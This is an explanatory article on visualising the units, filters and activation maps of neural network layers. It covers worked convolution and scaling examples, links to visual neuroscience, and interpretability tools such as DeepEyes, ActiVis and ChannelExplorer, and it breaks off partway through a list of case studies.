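# Unit heatmaps and convolutional activation maps: inspecting the neurons and filters of a neural network layer

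## What are a unit, a filter and an activation map?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a series of numerical stages called layers. The first layer starts from the pixels, each later layer combines the numbers from the layer before it into a new set, and the last layer gives the label. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines how the layers in between combine their numbers, by making small adjustments over many examples until the answers improve. The people who built a network may therefore know little about what any one layer computes, even when the network classifies photographs well.

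Researchers have two main ways to look inside a layer. One is to give the network a single input and draw the layer's outputs as a grid of cells coloured by value, called a layer grid. The other is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep the ones that produce the highest output from one part of the layer, called the top images for that part. Much of the method comes from work on image classifiers between 2013 and 2018.

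### Units and weights

A unit is one computing element of a layer. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the sum is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Most layers then put z through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. Image classifiers usually use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative z with 0 and leaves any other value unchanged. Despite its name, a ReLU is a function, not another unit. Without such a function, ten layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

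The unit's final output is a number called its activation. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input, so a picture of a layer's weights differs from a picture of its activations.

In a fully connected layer, each unit has its own weight for every number in the layer below. Convolutional layers are more efficient, which *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) attributes to two principles: local connectivity, where each unit connects only to a small patch of the input, and weight sharing, where the same weights are used at every position. The shared set of weights is called a filter, or in many papers a "kernel". A unit in a convolutional layer is one filter applied at one position. Notes on CS231n, a Stanford course on computer vision, describe it as a neuron fixed in space.

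### A convolution by hand

Take an image five pixels square, dark (0) in its two left columns and bright (1) in the other three, and a 3×3 filter with a bias of 0:

```
image           filter         activation map
0 0 1 1 1       -1  0  1       3 3 0
0 0 1 1 1       -1  0  1       3 3 0
0 0 1 1 1       -1  0  1       3 3 0
0 0 1 1 1
0 0 1 1 1
```

The filter starts over the top left corner of the image, where each weight is multiplied by the pixel beneath it and the nine products are added. Each row of that patch is 0 0 1 and contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the total is 3. The filter then moves one pixel to the right, where each row is 0 1 1 and again contributes 1, so the total is still 3. After one more move, each row is 1 1 1, the −1 and +1 cancel, and the total is 0. The filter has now reached the right edge, so it goes down a row and starts again from the left, giving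 the same three totals because all the rows of the image are alike. The 3×3 array of totals is the activation map, which many authors call a feature map.

The edge in the image runs between the second and third columns. In its first two placements, the filter is centred on these columns and straddles the edge, so the map's value is 3. The value is 0 where the filter covers only bright pixels, and it would also be 0 over a uniformly dark area. The map therefore marks where brightness rises from left to right. A horizontal edge produces only zeros, because each row under the filter is uniform. If the bright side is on the left, with rows of 1 1 1 0 0, the totals are 0 −3 −3, and a ReLU turns them into 0 0 0. Detecting that edge requires a second filter with the signs swapped.

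Different patches can produce the same activation, so the patch cannot be recovered from the activation alone. The first two patches above differ in their middle column, but both give 3 because the filter's middle weights are 0.

Designers can vary how the filter moves. The stride is the number of pixels between one placement and the next. It was 1 above; with a stride of 2 the filter skips the middle placement and the map shrinks to 2×2, each row reading 3 0. Designers also often add a border of zeros around the image, known as zero padding, so that the map does not shrink. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the general rule. For an image i pixels wide, a filter k wide, p zeros of padding on each side and a stride of s, the map has

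⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

positions across, where the brackets mean rounding down. The example has (5 − 3) / 1 + 1 = 3. One ring of zeros would keep the map at 5×5, at a price. Its middle rows would read 0 3 3 0 −3, and the −3 marks the place where the bright pixels meet the added zeros. The image has no edge there.

A pooling layer, which has no weights, often follows. It reduces each small window of a map to a single number, most commonly the largest (max pooling). Windows of 2×2, moved one step at a time, turn the map above into a 2×2 array of 3s. If the edge in the image shifts one pixel to the right, so that the rows are 0 0 0 1 1, the rows of the activation map become 0 3 3, but the pooled array is still all 3s. Pooling makes the network less sensitive to small shifts by discarding some of the information about position in the activation map.

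### Channels, and the shape of a real layer

A colour photograph is three arrays of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and a filter needs weights for all three. In lecture slides for a University of Washington course, Desai and Li (2025) apply a 5×5 filter to a 32×32 colour image. Each activation is a sum of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 products plus a bias, and the activations form a 28×28 map. A filter produces only one map however many arrays it takes as input, because it adds the products from all of them into the same sum.

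A layer usually has many filters. The outputs of one filter make up a channel, and the next layer's filters take the stack of channels as their input.

The standard example is AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, dates the rise of convolutional networks to 2012, when AlexNet far outdid earlier entries in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels of 13×13 units, one per filter, so it has 43,264 units but only 256 filters. Each filter is 3×3 and extends through 192 channels of the layer below, so it has 1,728 weights, and the whole layer has 442,368. If every unit had its own weight for each of the 64,896 activations in the layer below, conv5 would need about 2.8 billion weights.

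Each filter moves across its input in order, so a channel keeps the layout of the photograph. For example, the top left unit of every conv5 channel depends on the top left of the picture. A unit's receptive field is the area of the input that can affect its activation. This area is a 3×3 patch in the worked example and is larger in deeper layers.

The next layer with weights, fc6, is fully connected. It has 4,096 units, each with 9,216 weights, one for every number in the pooled output of conv5. These units have no position, so shuffling them along with their weights would not change what the network computes. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* that drawings of such layers carry no spatial information because the order of the units is irrelevant. Two bright cells appear side by side in a picture of fc6 only because of how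 the units happen to be numbered. The order of the 256 channels in conv5 is also arbitrary, but the arrangement of the 13×13 cells within each channel does carry spatial information.

### Maps that explain the output instead

Two other kinds of heatmap look much like activation maps, and readers easily confuse them. Both explain the network's final answer.

A class activation map highlights the regions of an image that count towards one category. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, the 2015 paper that introduced it, starts from the channels of the last convolutional layer. In the networks it covers, each of those channels is averaged down to one number, and each category c then has a weight for each channel k. If fₖ(x, y) is the activation of channel k at position (x, y), the class activation map is the weighted sum

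M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ fₖ(x, y)

If the 3 3 0 map above came from that last layer, a category with a weight of 2 on this channel and 0 on all the others would have a class activation map with rows of 6 6 0. The channel would add nothing to the class activation map of a category with a weight of 0 on it. The channel's own activation map would have rows of 3 3 0 for both categories.

A saliency map shows how much the score for a category would change if each pixel of the input image changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes this map from a gradient, and the result has the same shape as the image. An activation map records where one filter responded. It involves no category, and the network's answer may not depend on that response.

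Desai and Li use "activation map" in the sense given here, but *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, uses the term for the gradient of an activation with respect to the input. In the worked example, the first unit's activation is 3. Its gradient is −1 0 1 in each row of the top left patch, the same as the filter, and 0 for every other pixel. The gradient would be the same for any other image that gave the unit a positive sum. In deeper layers the gradient does vary with the image, but it still measures how sensitive the activation is to changes in the input, not how strongly the unit responds. The survey illustrates its usage with a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. The map highlights the parts of the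 spectrogram where a small change would most alter the output of the network's sixth layer.

"Unit" is also used inconsistently. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* uses it for a whole channel, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. If a paper lists 256 units in conv5, those are channels; by the definition used here, the layer has 43,264 units.

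### Single cells in the visual cortex

The practice of studying one element at a time by finding what makes it respond comes from neurophysiology. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting small spots of light and dark onto the retina. Hubel (1981) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, that for about a month the cells would not respond. Then, during a nine-hour recording, a cell began to fire fast as they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina, not to the dot. It fired for that line only within a narrow range of orientations. Their first full paper was *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959).

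*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reports a later, larger study of 303 cells from forty cats. It defines a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina or visual field over which one can influence the cell's firing. It classes 233 of the cells as "simple". These had separate regions where light raised the firing rate and regions where light suppressed it. Seventeen of them had just two such regions, side by side, and their best stationary stimulus was an edge lying exactly along the boundary.

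The −1 0 1 filter has this arrangement. Simple cells gave little or no response to uniform light, just as the filter gives 0 over a uniform patch. Hubel reports that a line at right angles to the preferred orientation also had no effect, and the filter gives 0 for a horizontal edge.

The other 70 cells were "complex". Many of these responded to a correctly oriented line almost anywhere in the receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions, similar to how max pooling combines neighbouring units. They had not traced this wiring, and in 1981 Hubel still described the exact connections behind orientation preference as unknown.

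Lindsay then follows the idea into computing. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a model that applied one grid of weights at every location of an image to produce a "plane" of simple cells, which is now called an activation map. The model then combined neighbouring cells of each plane into complex cells. By 1989 a small convolutional network could classify handwritten digits after supervised training.

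Neuroscientists still use the 1962 categories, though with some dissent. A 2025 paper on mathematical models of these cells, *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models for visual receptive fields*, characterises simple cells by the same balance between excitatory and inhibitory regions. *Wider Than the Sky*, an article from August 2025, proposes an alternative to the broader view that grew up around the discovery, that the cortex holds an orderly map of the world. Network units also differ from real neurons in some respects. Lindsay cites comparisons that found similar sparseness of response but differences in orientation tuning. The experimental method carried over to networks most directly. Nguyen and colleagues describe the search for a unit's "preferred stimuli" as the counterpart of Hubel and Wiesel's search with slides and spots.

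Recording the activity of units in an artificial network is far easier than recording from cells in a brain. Hubel and Wiesel needed 45 passes of an electrode to reach their 303 cells, and could record only one or a few at a time. Software can read out all 43,264 activations of conv5 for a photograph in a single run.

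## How is a layer drawn as a grid of coloured units for one input?

Drawing a layer grid requires no training and no data beyond the one input. It only requires choosing a layout, scale and colours, and these choices strongly affect what a viewer sees.

### From photograph to grid

*Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives complete code for a small network that tells cats from dogs.

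1. Run the input forward. The code resizes a photograph of a cat to 180×180 pixels, the size this network expects, and passes it through the layers.
2. Capture the output. A network normally returns only its final answer, so the code builds a second model from the same layers that returns nine arrays, one for each convolution and pooling layer. The first array is 178×178×32, or 32 channels of 178×178 units.
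3. Give each channel a tile, with one cell per unit. The tile is the channel's activation map.
4. Scale the values. An activation can be any number, but an ordinary image file holds whole numbers from 0 to 255.
5. Apply a colour map, which is a table that assigns a colour to each of those 256 levels. A grey map runs from black to white. The chapter uses one named viridis, which runs from dark purple through green to yellow.
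6. Lay the tiles side by side, 16 to a row, with a gap of one pixel between them. The 32 channels of the first layer fill two rows, and the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer, each only 7×7, fill 32.

Programs differ in what they do when the channels do not fill the grid, so this is worth checking. The chapter's code rounds the number of rows down, so it would drop the last 8 channels of a 40-channel layer without warning. An example notebook from Caffe, an early deep-learning package, rounds up. AlexNet's third convolutional layer has 384 channels, which need a 20×20 grid, and the notebook fills the 16 spare places with mid-grey. Inactive units are black in that picture, so the plain grey tiles at the end are empty places, not channels.

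*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes a layer's output as a cube with two dimensions for position and one for channel. A layer grid cuts this cube into one slice per channel. Cutting it at a single position instead gives one value per channel, which for conv5 would be 256 numbers for one part of the picture.

A fully connected layer has no activation maps, so each unit gets a single coloured cell. Four units with activations of 0, 2, 0.5 and 0 make a 2×2 grid with one white cell, one dark grey cell and two black ones. The 4,096 units of fc6 fit a 64×64 grid. The Caffe notebook instead plots the 4,096 values as a line and adds a histogram of the positive ones. The histogram shows how many units are active, and how strongly, without making any two look like neighbours.

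### Where a cell is and where a tile is

Each position inside a tile corresponds to a position in the photograph. If the cat moves to the right, the bright patch in the tile for a filter that responds to cats also moves to the right, but stays within that tile.

The order of the tiles is arbitrary, like that of the channels, so a cluster of bright tiles in one corner of a grid means nothing. Tiles with the same number in two networks may also show different features. Deep Learning with Python describes the sixth channel in the first layer of its example network, which seems to detect diagonal edges, but warns that readers who train the same network may find something else there because training does not produce the same filters every time.

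### The Deep Visualization Toolbox

At a 2014 machine-learning conference, Yosinski and Lipson's demonstration *Playing with Convnets* connected a video camera to a trained convolutional network so that people in the audience could watch the activations they caused. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues released the Deep Visualization Toolbox, open-source software that does the same on a user's computer. It uses a network nearly identical to AlexNet and takes image files or live webcam video as input.

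The toolbox shows a whole layer at once. For conv5, it draws 256 grey tiles, each with 13×13 cells, in a 16×16 grid. The tiles fill the grid row by row, in an order the paper calls arbitrary. With channels, rows and columns numbered from 0, channel 151, which responds to faces, is in row 9, column 7 (151 = 9 × 16 + 7). The user can select a tile to enlarge it, and other panels show the channel's synthetic images and the images that activate it most strongly.

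Live video can help a user work out what caused a bright patch in a tile. A photograph of a person holding a cup may produce a patch without making clear whether the hand or the cup caused it. In front of a camera, the user can put the cup down and see whether the patch disappears. Yosinski and colleagues recommend testing this way, by moving objects around, covering them or combining them. Video also shows how stable a layer is. They saw the activations of fc6 and fc7 change noticeably with tiny changes in the input, while much of the computation in lower layers was steadier. The final probabilities often shifted because of webcam noise alone, at least when the scene contained none of the thousand categories the network was trained to recognise.

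Two features of AlexNet made the design practical. The first convolutional layer, which has the most activations, takes up only 550×550 pixels, so any layer fits on one screen. The network also has a single path from input to output, so a picture of one layer includes everything that passes through to the answer. Many later networks have shortcut connections that carry activations past some layers, so a picture of one layer can be incomplete.

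Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found that comparing tiles by eye is tedious and unreliable with thousands of channels. Their tool summarises each channel's response to each image as a single number and sorts the channels, by default according to how much their responses differ between categories. The viewer opens individual maps only after this sorting. Unlike in the toolbox, the order of the channels is meaningful, though it depends on the measure and the images the user has loaded.

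The toolbox's code was last changed in January 2020, according to its catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox*. Newer tools still offer the live view. *asanAI* (Koch and Ghiasvand, 2025) describes a teaching program that runs in a web browser, accepts a webcam stream, and can show the input, filters and output of every layer whose output has the shape of an image.

### One scale for the layer or one for each channel

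The scaling step decides which activations a viewer can see at all. One approach uses the same scale for every channel:

v = (a − min) / (max − min)

Here a is an activation, min and max are the lowest and highest activations anywhere in the layer, and v runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). MathWorks' MATLAB example *Visualize Activations of a Convolutional Neural Network* scales the 64 channels of a small classifier's first layer this way and arranges them in an 8×8 grid. The Caffe notebook uses the same formula, but for its first two layers it draws only 36 channels and takes the minimum and maximum from those.

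The code in Deep Learning with Python gives each channel its own scale:

v = 64 × (a − mean) / sd + 128

The mean and the standard deviation (sd) come from that channel's map alone. The code then clips the result to the range 0 to 255. It skips a channel whose activations are all zero and leaves it at 0.

Take two channels of 2×2 units, A with activations 0 0 0 4 and B with 0 0 0 0.04. The mean of A is 1 and its standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73. A zero in A therefore becomes 64 × (0 − 1) / 1.73 + 128, or about 91, and the 4 becomes about 239. In B the mean and standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, so the division cancels the difference. With the shared scale stretched to the same range of 0 to 255, the results are:

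```
            activations      shared scale      scale per channel
A           0   0            0     0           91    91
            0   4            0   255           91   239

B           0   0            0     0           91    91
            0   0.04         0     3           91   239
```

Scaling each channel separately makes A and B look identical. The shared scale shows that A responds far more strongly, but B's level of 3 out of 255 is almost indistinguishable from black, so a viewer would probably conclude that B had not responded.

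Because each channel is scaled separately, an activation of zero has no fixed colour. It is at level 91 in the tiles above, but at about 37 in the 3×3 edge map with rows of 3 3 0, where zeros are rarer and lie further below the mean. In a 13×13 tile with one active unit, the other 168 cells are at about 123, nearly halfway up the colour map, however strong the active unit is. A channel that is zero everywhere stays at 0 and looks darker than any of these backgrounds. Clipping also discards differences. If a 13×13 tile contains one activation of 4, one of 1 and zeros elsewhere, both active units exceed the top of the scale and appear at 255.

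A shared scale gives zero the same shade throughout the picture, but that shade depends on the layer and the input. Before a ReLU, activations can be negative. Zero is mid-grey if they run from −3 to 3, and a darker grey, a quarter of the way from black to white, if they run from −1 to 3. In a MathWorks example, white marks strong positive activations, black marks strong negative ones, and a mostly grey channel is responding weakly. After the ReLU, black usually means zero. The same example draws two channels before and after the ReLU, and the dark regions prominent in the first picture disappear in the second because the ReLU does not pass negative values to the next layer.

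Scales can also differ between two pictures that a reader is meant to compare. The MathWorks example tests whether those two channels respond to eyes by using a second photograph in which one eye is closed. Its code scales the activations separately for each photograph, so the strongest activation is white both times. The pictures can show where the channels respond, which is enough for the example's conclusion that both respond to individual eyes, but they can't show whether closing an eye halved the strongest response.

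Yosinski and colleagues measured average activations in AlexNet's first layer over a large set of photographs and across four separately trained networks. The five edge filters tuned to the coarsest patterns averaged 90, about 17 times the 5.4 average of the five tuned to the finest. If 90 were drawn as white on a 0–255 grey scale, 5.4 would be drawn at level 15, so a shared scale tends to hide the filters for fine detail. In higher layers, most channels had similar averages, but a few had unusually large or small ones.

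Transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, have far larger exceptions. They process text in short pieces called tokens and images in patches, and hold a list of activations for each piece. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a very few of these activations can be 100,000 times larger than the others. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports activations hundreds or thousands of times the typical size in every trained transformer examined so far. In transformers for images, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found fewer than ten neurons with consistently large activations at certain outlier patches. When the peak is a thousand times the typical value, a shared scale puts the typical activation at about a quarter of one level out of 255, so the grid would be black except for a few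 cells.

Scaling by channel does not solve the problem. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) studied transformers that generate images, where the massive activations are about 100 times the median. These activations occupy a few fixed channels and appear at every patch. They vary little between patches relative to their size, so they hold little information about any particular place in the image. Subtracting the channel's mean removes the high average that makes the channel unusual, and dividing by its small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences between patches. A channel with activations of 100, 100, 100 and 101 comes out at 91, 91, 91 and 239, the same as channel A.

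A separate scale for each channel is better for seeing where each filter responds, while a shared scale is better for seeing which filters respond most. Printing each tile's minimum and maximum beside it would let a reader see both. To compare photographs, a reader needs the same scale for all of them. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues set theirs from the layer's minimum and maximum over all channels and all images. Live video also needs a fixed scale. If a program recomputed a shared scale for every frame, a tile could darken only because a different channel had become brighter.

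### Colour and enlargement

A colour map can hide patterns in the data or add false ones. Kovesi (2016), in *How to Design Good Colour Maps*, notes that many maps have flat spots, where a range of values looks the same, and that these can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the total data range. Other maps have sudden jumps that look like edges. Kovesi's most important requirement for showing fine structure is that lightness change at an even rate. Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, make a similar case against rainbow-like maps and add that people with colour-vision deficiency cannot read some common maps, such as red-to-green ones.

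Grey and viridis both avoid these faults. Viridis gets steadily lighter from one end to the other, and the documentation of Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, lists it among its "perceptually uniform" maps. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) still uses a rainbow map called Jet by default. Jet runs from dark blue through cyan and yellow to dark red, so the lightest colours mark mid-range activations and both extremes are dark.

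Activations from before a ReLU need a different kind of colour map, because their sign matters. An older edition of the Matplotlib guide recommends a diverging colour map, in which two colours meet at a neutral one, for data that deviate around zero. The neutral colour marks zero only if the scale extends equally far in both directions, for example from −3 to 3. Neither formula above guarantees this, because the shared scale puts the midpoint halfway between the minimum and the maximum, and the per-channel scale puts it at the channel's mean.

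Enlarging a tile can also mislead. When a 13×13 map is stretched over a 227×227 photograph, each cell becomes about 17 pixels wide. The Caffe notebook leaves the cells as visible squares. *ChannelExplorer* blends neighbouring values, which produces smooth blobs whose outlines seem to follow the objects more precisely than the map's 169 values allow. It then overlays the map on the photograph, mixing 60% of the map's colour with 40% of the photograph's. The same activation therefore looks different over snow and over dark fur, so comparing strengths requires the map on its own.

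### TensorFlow Playground

One of the best-known pictures of a network's units, in TensorFlow Playground, uses a different kind of heatmap. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes this web page, where visitors build and train a small network without writing code. Each input is a point on a plane, given by two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The network might learn, for example, to separate an inner cluster of points from a ring around it. The page draws each unit as a small box with a heatmap inside.

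The axes of this heatmap are the two input numbers, and each cell shows the unit's output for one pair of values. Suppose a unit computes x₁ − x₂ and applies a ReLU. With x₁ running from −1 to 1 across the tile and x₂ from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top, nine sample points give:

```
              x₁ = -1    x₁ = 0    x₁ = 1
x₂ =  1          0          0         0
x₂ =  0          0          0         1
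x₂ = -1          0          1         2
```

The whole tile shows one unit's output for every input in the square, at whatever resolution the designer chooses. A layer grid for the single input (1, −1) would give this unit one cell, with the value 2. Neighbouring cells in a Playground tile represent similar inputs, but in a conv5 tile they are different units that respond to nearby parts of the same photograph. The Playground's colours show the sign of the output, with orange generally standing for negative values and blue for positive ones, according to its own page, TensorFlow's *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*.

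Because each tile describes a unit's behaviour on all inputs, the Playground can show things that a layer grid for one input cannot. Units in the first layer divide the plane with a straight line, as in the example, and later units combine these into curved or enclosed regions. Smilkov and colleagues note that redundancy is often easy to see. In one of their networks, several units in the first hidden layer had essentially learned to separate the two classes, which left little for the rest to do. Failed training is also visible, because the tiles do not become more complex from layer to layer. With the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) set to its maximum, the network produced harsh, high-contrast tiles that did not classify the data.

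Smilkov and colleagues suggested that similar techniques could also help explain convolutional networks, but *NeuroViz* (2026), which presents a newer browser tool for watching small networks train, still lists the Playground as limited to feedforward networks, the simple kind in its diagrams. Images are difficult to handle this way because they have so many inputs. *Exploring Neural Networks Visually in the Browser*, which describes a similar sandbox, explains that its author kept to two inputs and one output so that a plot could cover the whole input range, whereas images have thousands of dimensions or more. Sampling two inputs at 100 values each takes 10,000 runs of the network. The 5×5 image in the edge example has 25 inputs, which would allow 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible images even if every pixel were only black or white. A colour photograph for AlexNet has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587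 inputs.

A flat tile has only two axes, so faster computers would not help. A program could use two pixels as the axes and hold all the others fixed, but the tile would depend on which pixels it chose and on the photograph that supplied the rest. For the top left unit in the edge example, two pixels from the middle column of its patch would give a tile of a single colour, since the filter's weights there are 0. A pixel from the left column and one from the right would give a tile whose values change smoothly, and changing any other pixel in those two columns would raise or lower the values across the whole tile.

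## What does a heatmap of a layer show over many inputs?

A program can run thousands of photographs through a network and summarise how each channel responds, though the summary can't cover every possible photograph. A layer grid for one input doesn't show why a tile is black. If a tile is black for a photograph of a cat, its filter may respond only to bicycles, or it may never respond to anything. Distinguishing these cases requires more inputs, but a picture of many inputs has to leave out most of the activations, since conv5 alone produces 43 million for 1,000 photographs.

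### One number for a channel

The usual first step reduces a channel's activation map to one number per input. Three common choices are the maximum, the mean and the share of positions with an activation above zero. Here they are for the edge map from the worked example and three other 3×3 maps:

| Activation map | Maximum | Mean | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of 3 3 0 | 3 | 2 | 6/9 |
| One unit at 3, the rest at 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 1/9 |
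| One unit at 18, the rest at 0 | 18 | 2 | 1/9 |
| Every unit at 2 | 2 | 2 | 9/9 |

The maximum doesn't measure how much of the map is active, so a whole edge and a single bright unit both score 3. The mean depends on both the number of active positions and their strength, so three very different maps all have a mean of 2. It can also make a small response hard to see, since a 13×13 map with a single 3 and zeros elsewhere has a mean of about 0.02. The share of active positions doesn't depend on strength, so it is the same for a map with a single 3 as for one with a single 18. None of the three summaries includes position, so a filter that responds to a dog's eye and one that responds to the corner of the frame can have identical summaries.

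Units in a fully connected layer already give one number per input, so they don't need this step. For either kind of layer, the designer then has to decide whether to also combine the values across inputs or keep them separate.

### DeepEyes: one cell for each filter

*DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018), a tool for inspecting a network while it trains, combines many inputs into one heatmap. Its Activation Heatmap has one cell per filter. The tool samples random patches from the training images, by default enough to cover at least half of each image. Each patch is the size of a receptive field, so it gives one activation per filter. The user can colour each cell by its filter's maximum activation over all the patches, or by how often the filter's activation exceeds half of the highest maximum in the layer.

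The heatmap is meant to expose "dead" filters, which respond to no patch, and filters that respond to every patch. Neither kind helps later layers to tell inputs apart, and a filter with a constant output does no more than a bias could. Four invented filters show what each colouring can detect:

```
            patch 1   2   3   4      maximum    share above 5
filter A         10   0   0   0        10           1/4
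filter B          4   4   4   4         4            0
filter C          6   6   6   6         6           4/4
filter D          0   0   0   0         0            0
```

The threshold is 5, half the highest maximum of 10. Colouring by frequency picks out C, but B, which also responds to every patch, looks the same as the dead filter D. If a fifth patch drove A to 14, the threshold would rise to 7 and C would look dead as well. Colouring by the maximum separates B from D but doesn't show that B and C never vary. Frequency can also make a filter look constant when its output does distinguish between patches. For example, a filter with activations of 6, 9, 7 and 10 would score 4/4.

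During training, a filter's maximum may date from before its weights changed. The program therefore records the last training step, or iteration, at which the filter exceeded 80% of its maximum, and draws the filter's cell smaller the longer ago that step was. A small cell in a strong colour marks a filter that once responded strongly but may have since stopped responding.

The design is compact. At 5×5 pixels per cell, the 4,096 units of AlexNet's fc6 fill a square of 320×320 pixels.

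Pezzotti and colleagues demonstrate the heatmap on a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network has convolutional layers of 20 and 50 filters, followed by fully connected layers of 500 and 10 units. After 100 training iterations, ten of the 20 filters in the first layer had very low maximum activations, and several filters were highly active on every input. They concluded that the layer was too large. However, another view in the same tool showed the first layer still changing after 80 iterations and stable after 300, and they advise analysing a layer only once it is stable.

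They then cut the first layer to 10 filters and the first fully connected layer to 100 units. The original and smaller networks both reached 98.2% accuracy after 2,000 iterations. Ten filters are therefore enough for this task, but this doesn't show that the ten quiet filters were the unnecessary ones. Testing that would have required ablating each of the original filters, which means setting its activations to zero and measuring what changes.

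### Measuring redundancy

A filter can also be superfluous because another does the same job. For two filters i and j with activations aᵢ and aⱼ on the same patches, DeepEyes computes

similarity = Σ min(aᵢ, aⱼ) / Σ max(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Suppose one filter's activations on three patches are 1, 0 and 3, and another's are 2, 0 and 3. Adding the smaller value on each patch gives 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, and adding the larger gives 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. The similarity is 4/5 = 0.8, and identical outputs would give 1. The tool draws the filters as points, with similar ones close together. Dead units and the duplicates in this view were the reasons for shrinking the 500-unit layer.

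The measure is sensitive to scale. Two filters with activations (1, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 6) follow the same pattern, but their similarity is only 4/8 = 0.5. A later layer could use either filter in place of the other by doubling or halving a weight.

It also compares filters only in pairs. Take three filters with activations of 2 0 0, 0 0 2 and 2 0 2. The third is exactly the sum of the other two, but its similarity of 0.5 with each of them looks unremarkable. This matters more in deeper layers. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) found that in three image classifiers, redundancy shifts with depth from single duplicates to groups of channels that together reproduce another channel.

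### ActiVis: inputs against neurons

In *ActiVis*, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2018) show which inputs caused a response, which a single colour per filter can't do. They use a matrix with one column per neuron and one row per input or group of inputs. Each entry is a circle, darker for a stronger activation. They designed the tool with more than 15 engineers and researchers at Facebook, where much of the data was text or numbers. Their running example is a network that sorts 5,500 questions into six categories, such as location.

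A group's row shows each neuron's average activation over the inputs in that group. To compute these averages, the program makes a table S with a row per input and a column per group, and enters 1 where an input belongs to a group and 0 elsewhere. If A is the table of activations, with a row per input and a column per neuron, then SᵀA contains each neuron's total activation over each group, and dividing each row by its group's size gives the averages. This takes roughly as long as testing the network, and Kahng and colleagues ran it on a dataset with 5 million training examples.

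Users can define a group by category, by a phrase in the text, or by a condition such as an age above 20. They can also sort the columns by their averages for one category, such as location. A typical location question then has its dark circles at the same end of the row as the category does, so an unusual question is easy to spot.

Averages hide differences within a group. A neuron with activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2 on four questions gets the same circle as one with 0, 0, 0 and 8, because both average 2. Kahng and colleagues first addressed this by adding statistics such as the variance, but some researchers at Facebook warned that these could also mislead. The designers added a scatter plot instead, in which each dot is an input and inputs with similar activations lie close together.

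Three Facebook employees tried the tool on their own text classifiers in hour-long sessions. One, a data scientist, noticed that some neurons were not active at all and that some texts with very different content had similar activations. She suspected that other training settings would improve the model and decided to change them, but the paper doesn't report the result. The paper also describes a usage scenario, based on discussions with staff, in which "Alice" sees that many neurons have activations close to zero, trains models with different settings, including fewer neurons, and gets better performance from some of them. Because this is only a scenario, her success is not evidence that the method works.

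### ChannelExplorer: images against channels

The 2025 tool ChannelExplorer transposes the matrix, with a row for each channel and a column for each image. It can summarize an activation map in four ways: the mean, the maximum, the square root of the sum of squares, or a sum that leaves out activations below an automatically chosen cut-off. The last is the default, and Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues preferred it for the heatmap because it gave the most consistent stripes for the classifier InceptionV3. A stripe is a run of dark cells across all the images of one category, which suggests that the channel responds to something typical of that category. In one late layer, for example, the top two rows have stripes for tiger sharks.

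All four summaries ignore the sign of an activation, and the tool applies them before any ReLU. A channel whose activations are all −5 therefore counts as strongly active, even though the ReLU would output only zeros. Someone looking for dead channels could miss this one.

A second view compares images by the set of channels with the highest summaries for each image. The similarity of two images is the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the sets are channels 1, 4 and 7 and channels 4, 7 and 9, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. This kind of ratio is called a Jaccard similarity. DeepEyes also uses one, but to compare two filters across inputs.

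Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues put the tool to work in four cases:

- **Grouping categories.** In InceptionV3, images of bison and ox shared many top channels, as did ibex and bighorn. A scatter plot of the images split ox into musk oxen and bulls, and bison into animals in cold and hot surroundings. After the team retrained the last layer with 1,002 categories in place of 1,000, accuracy was unchanged.
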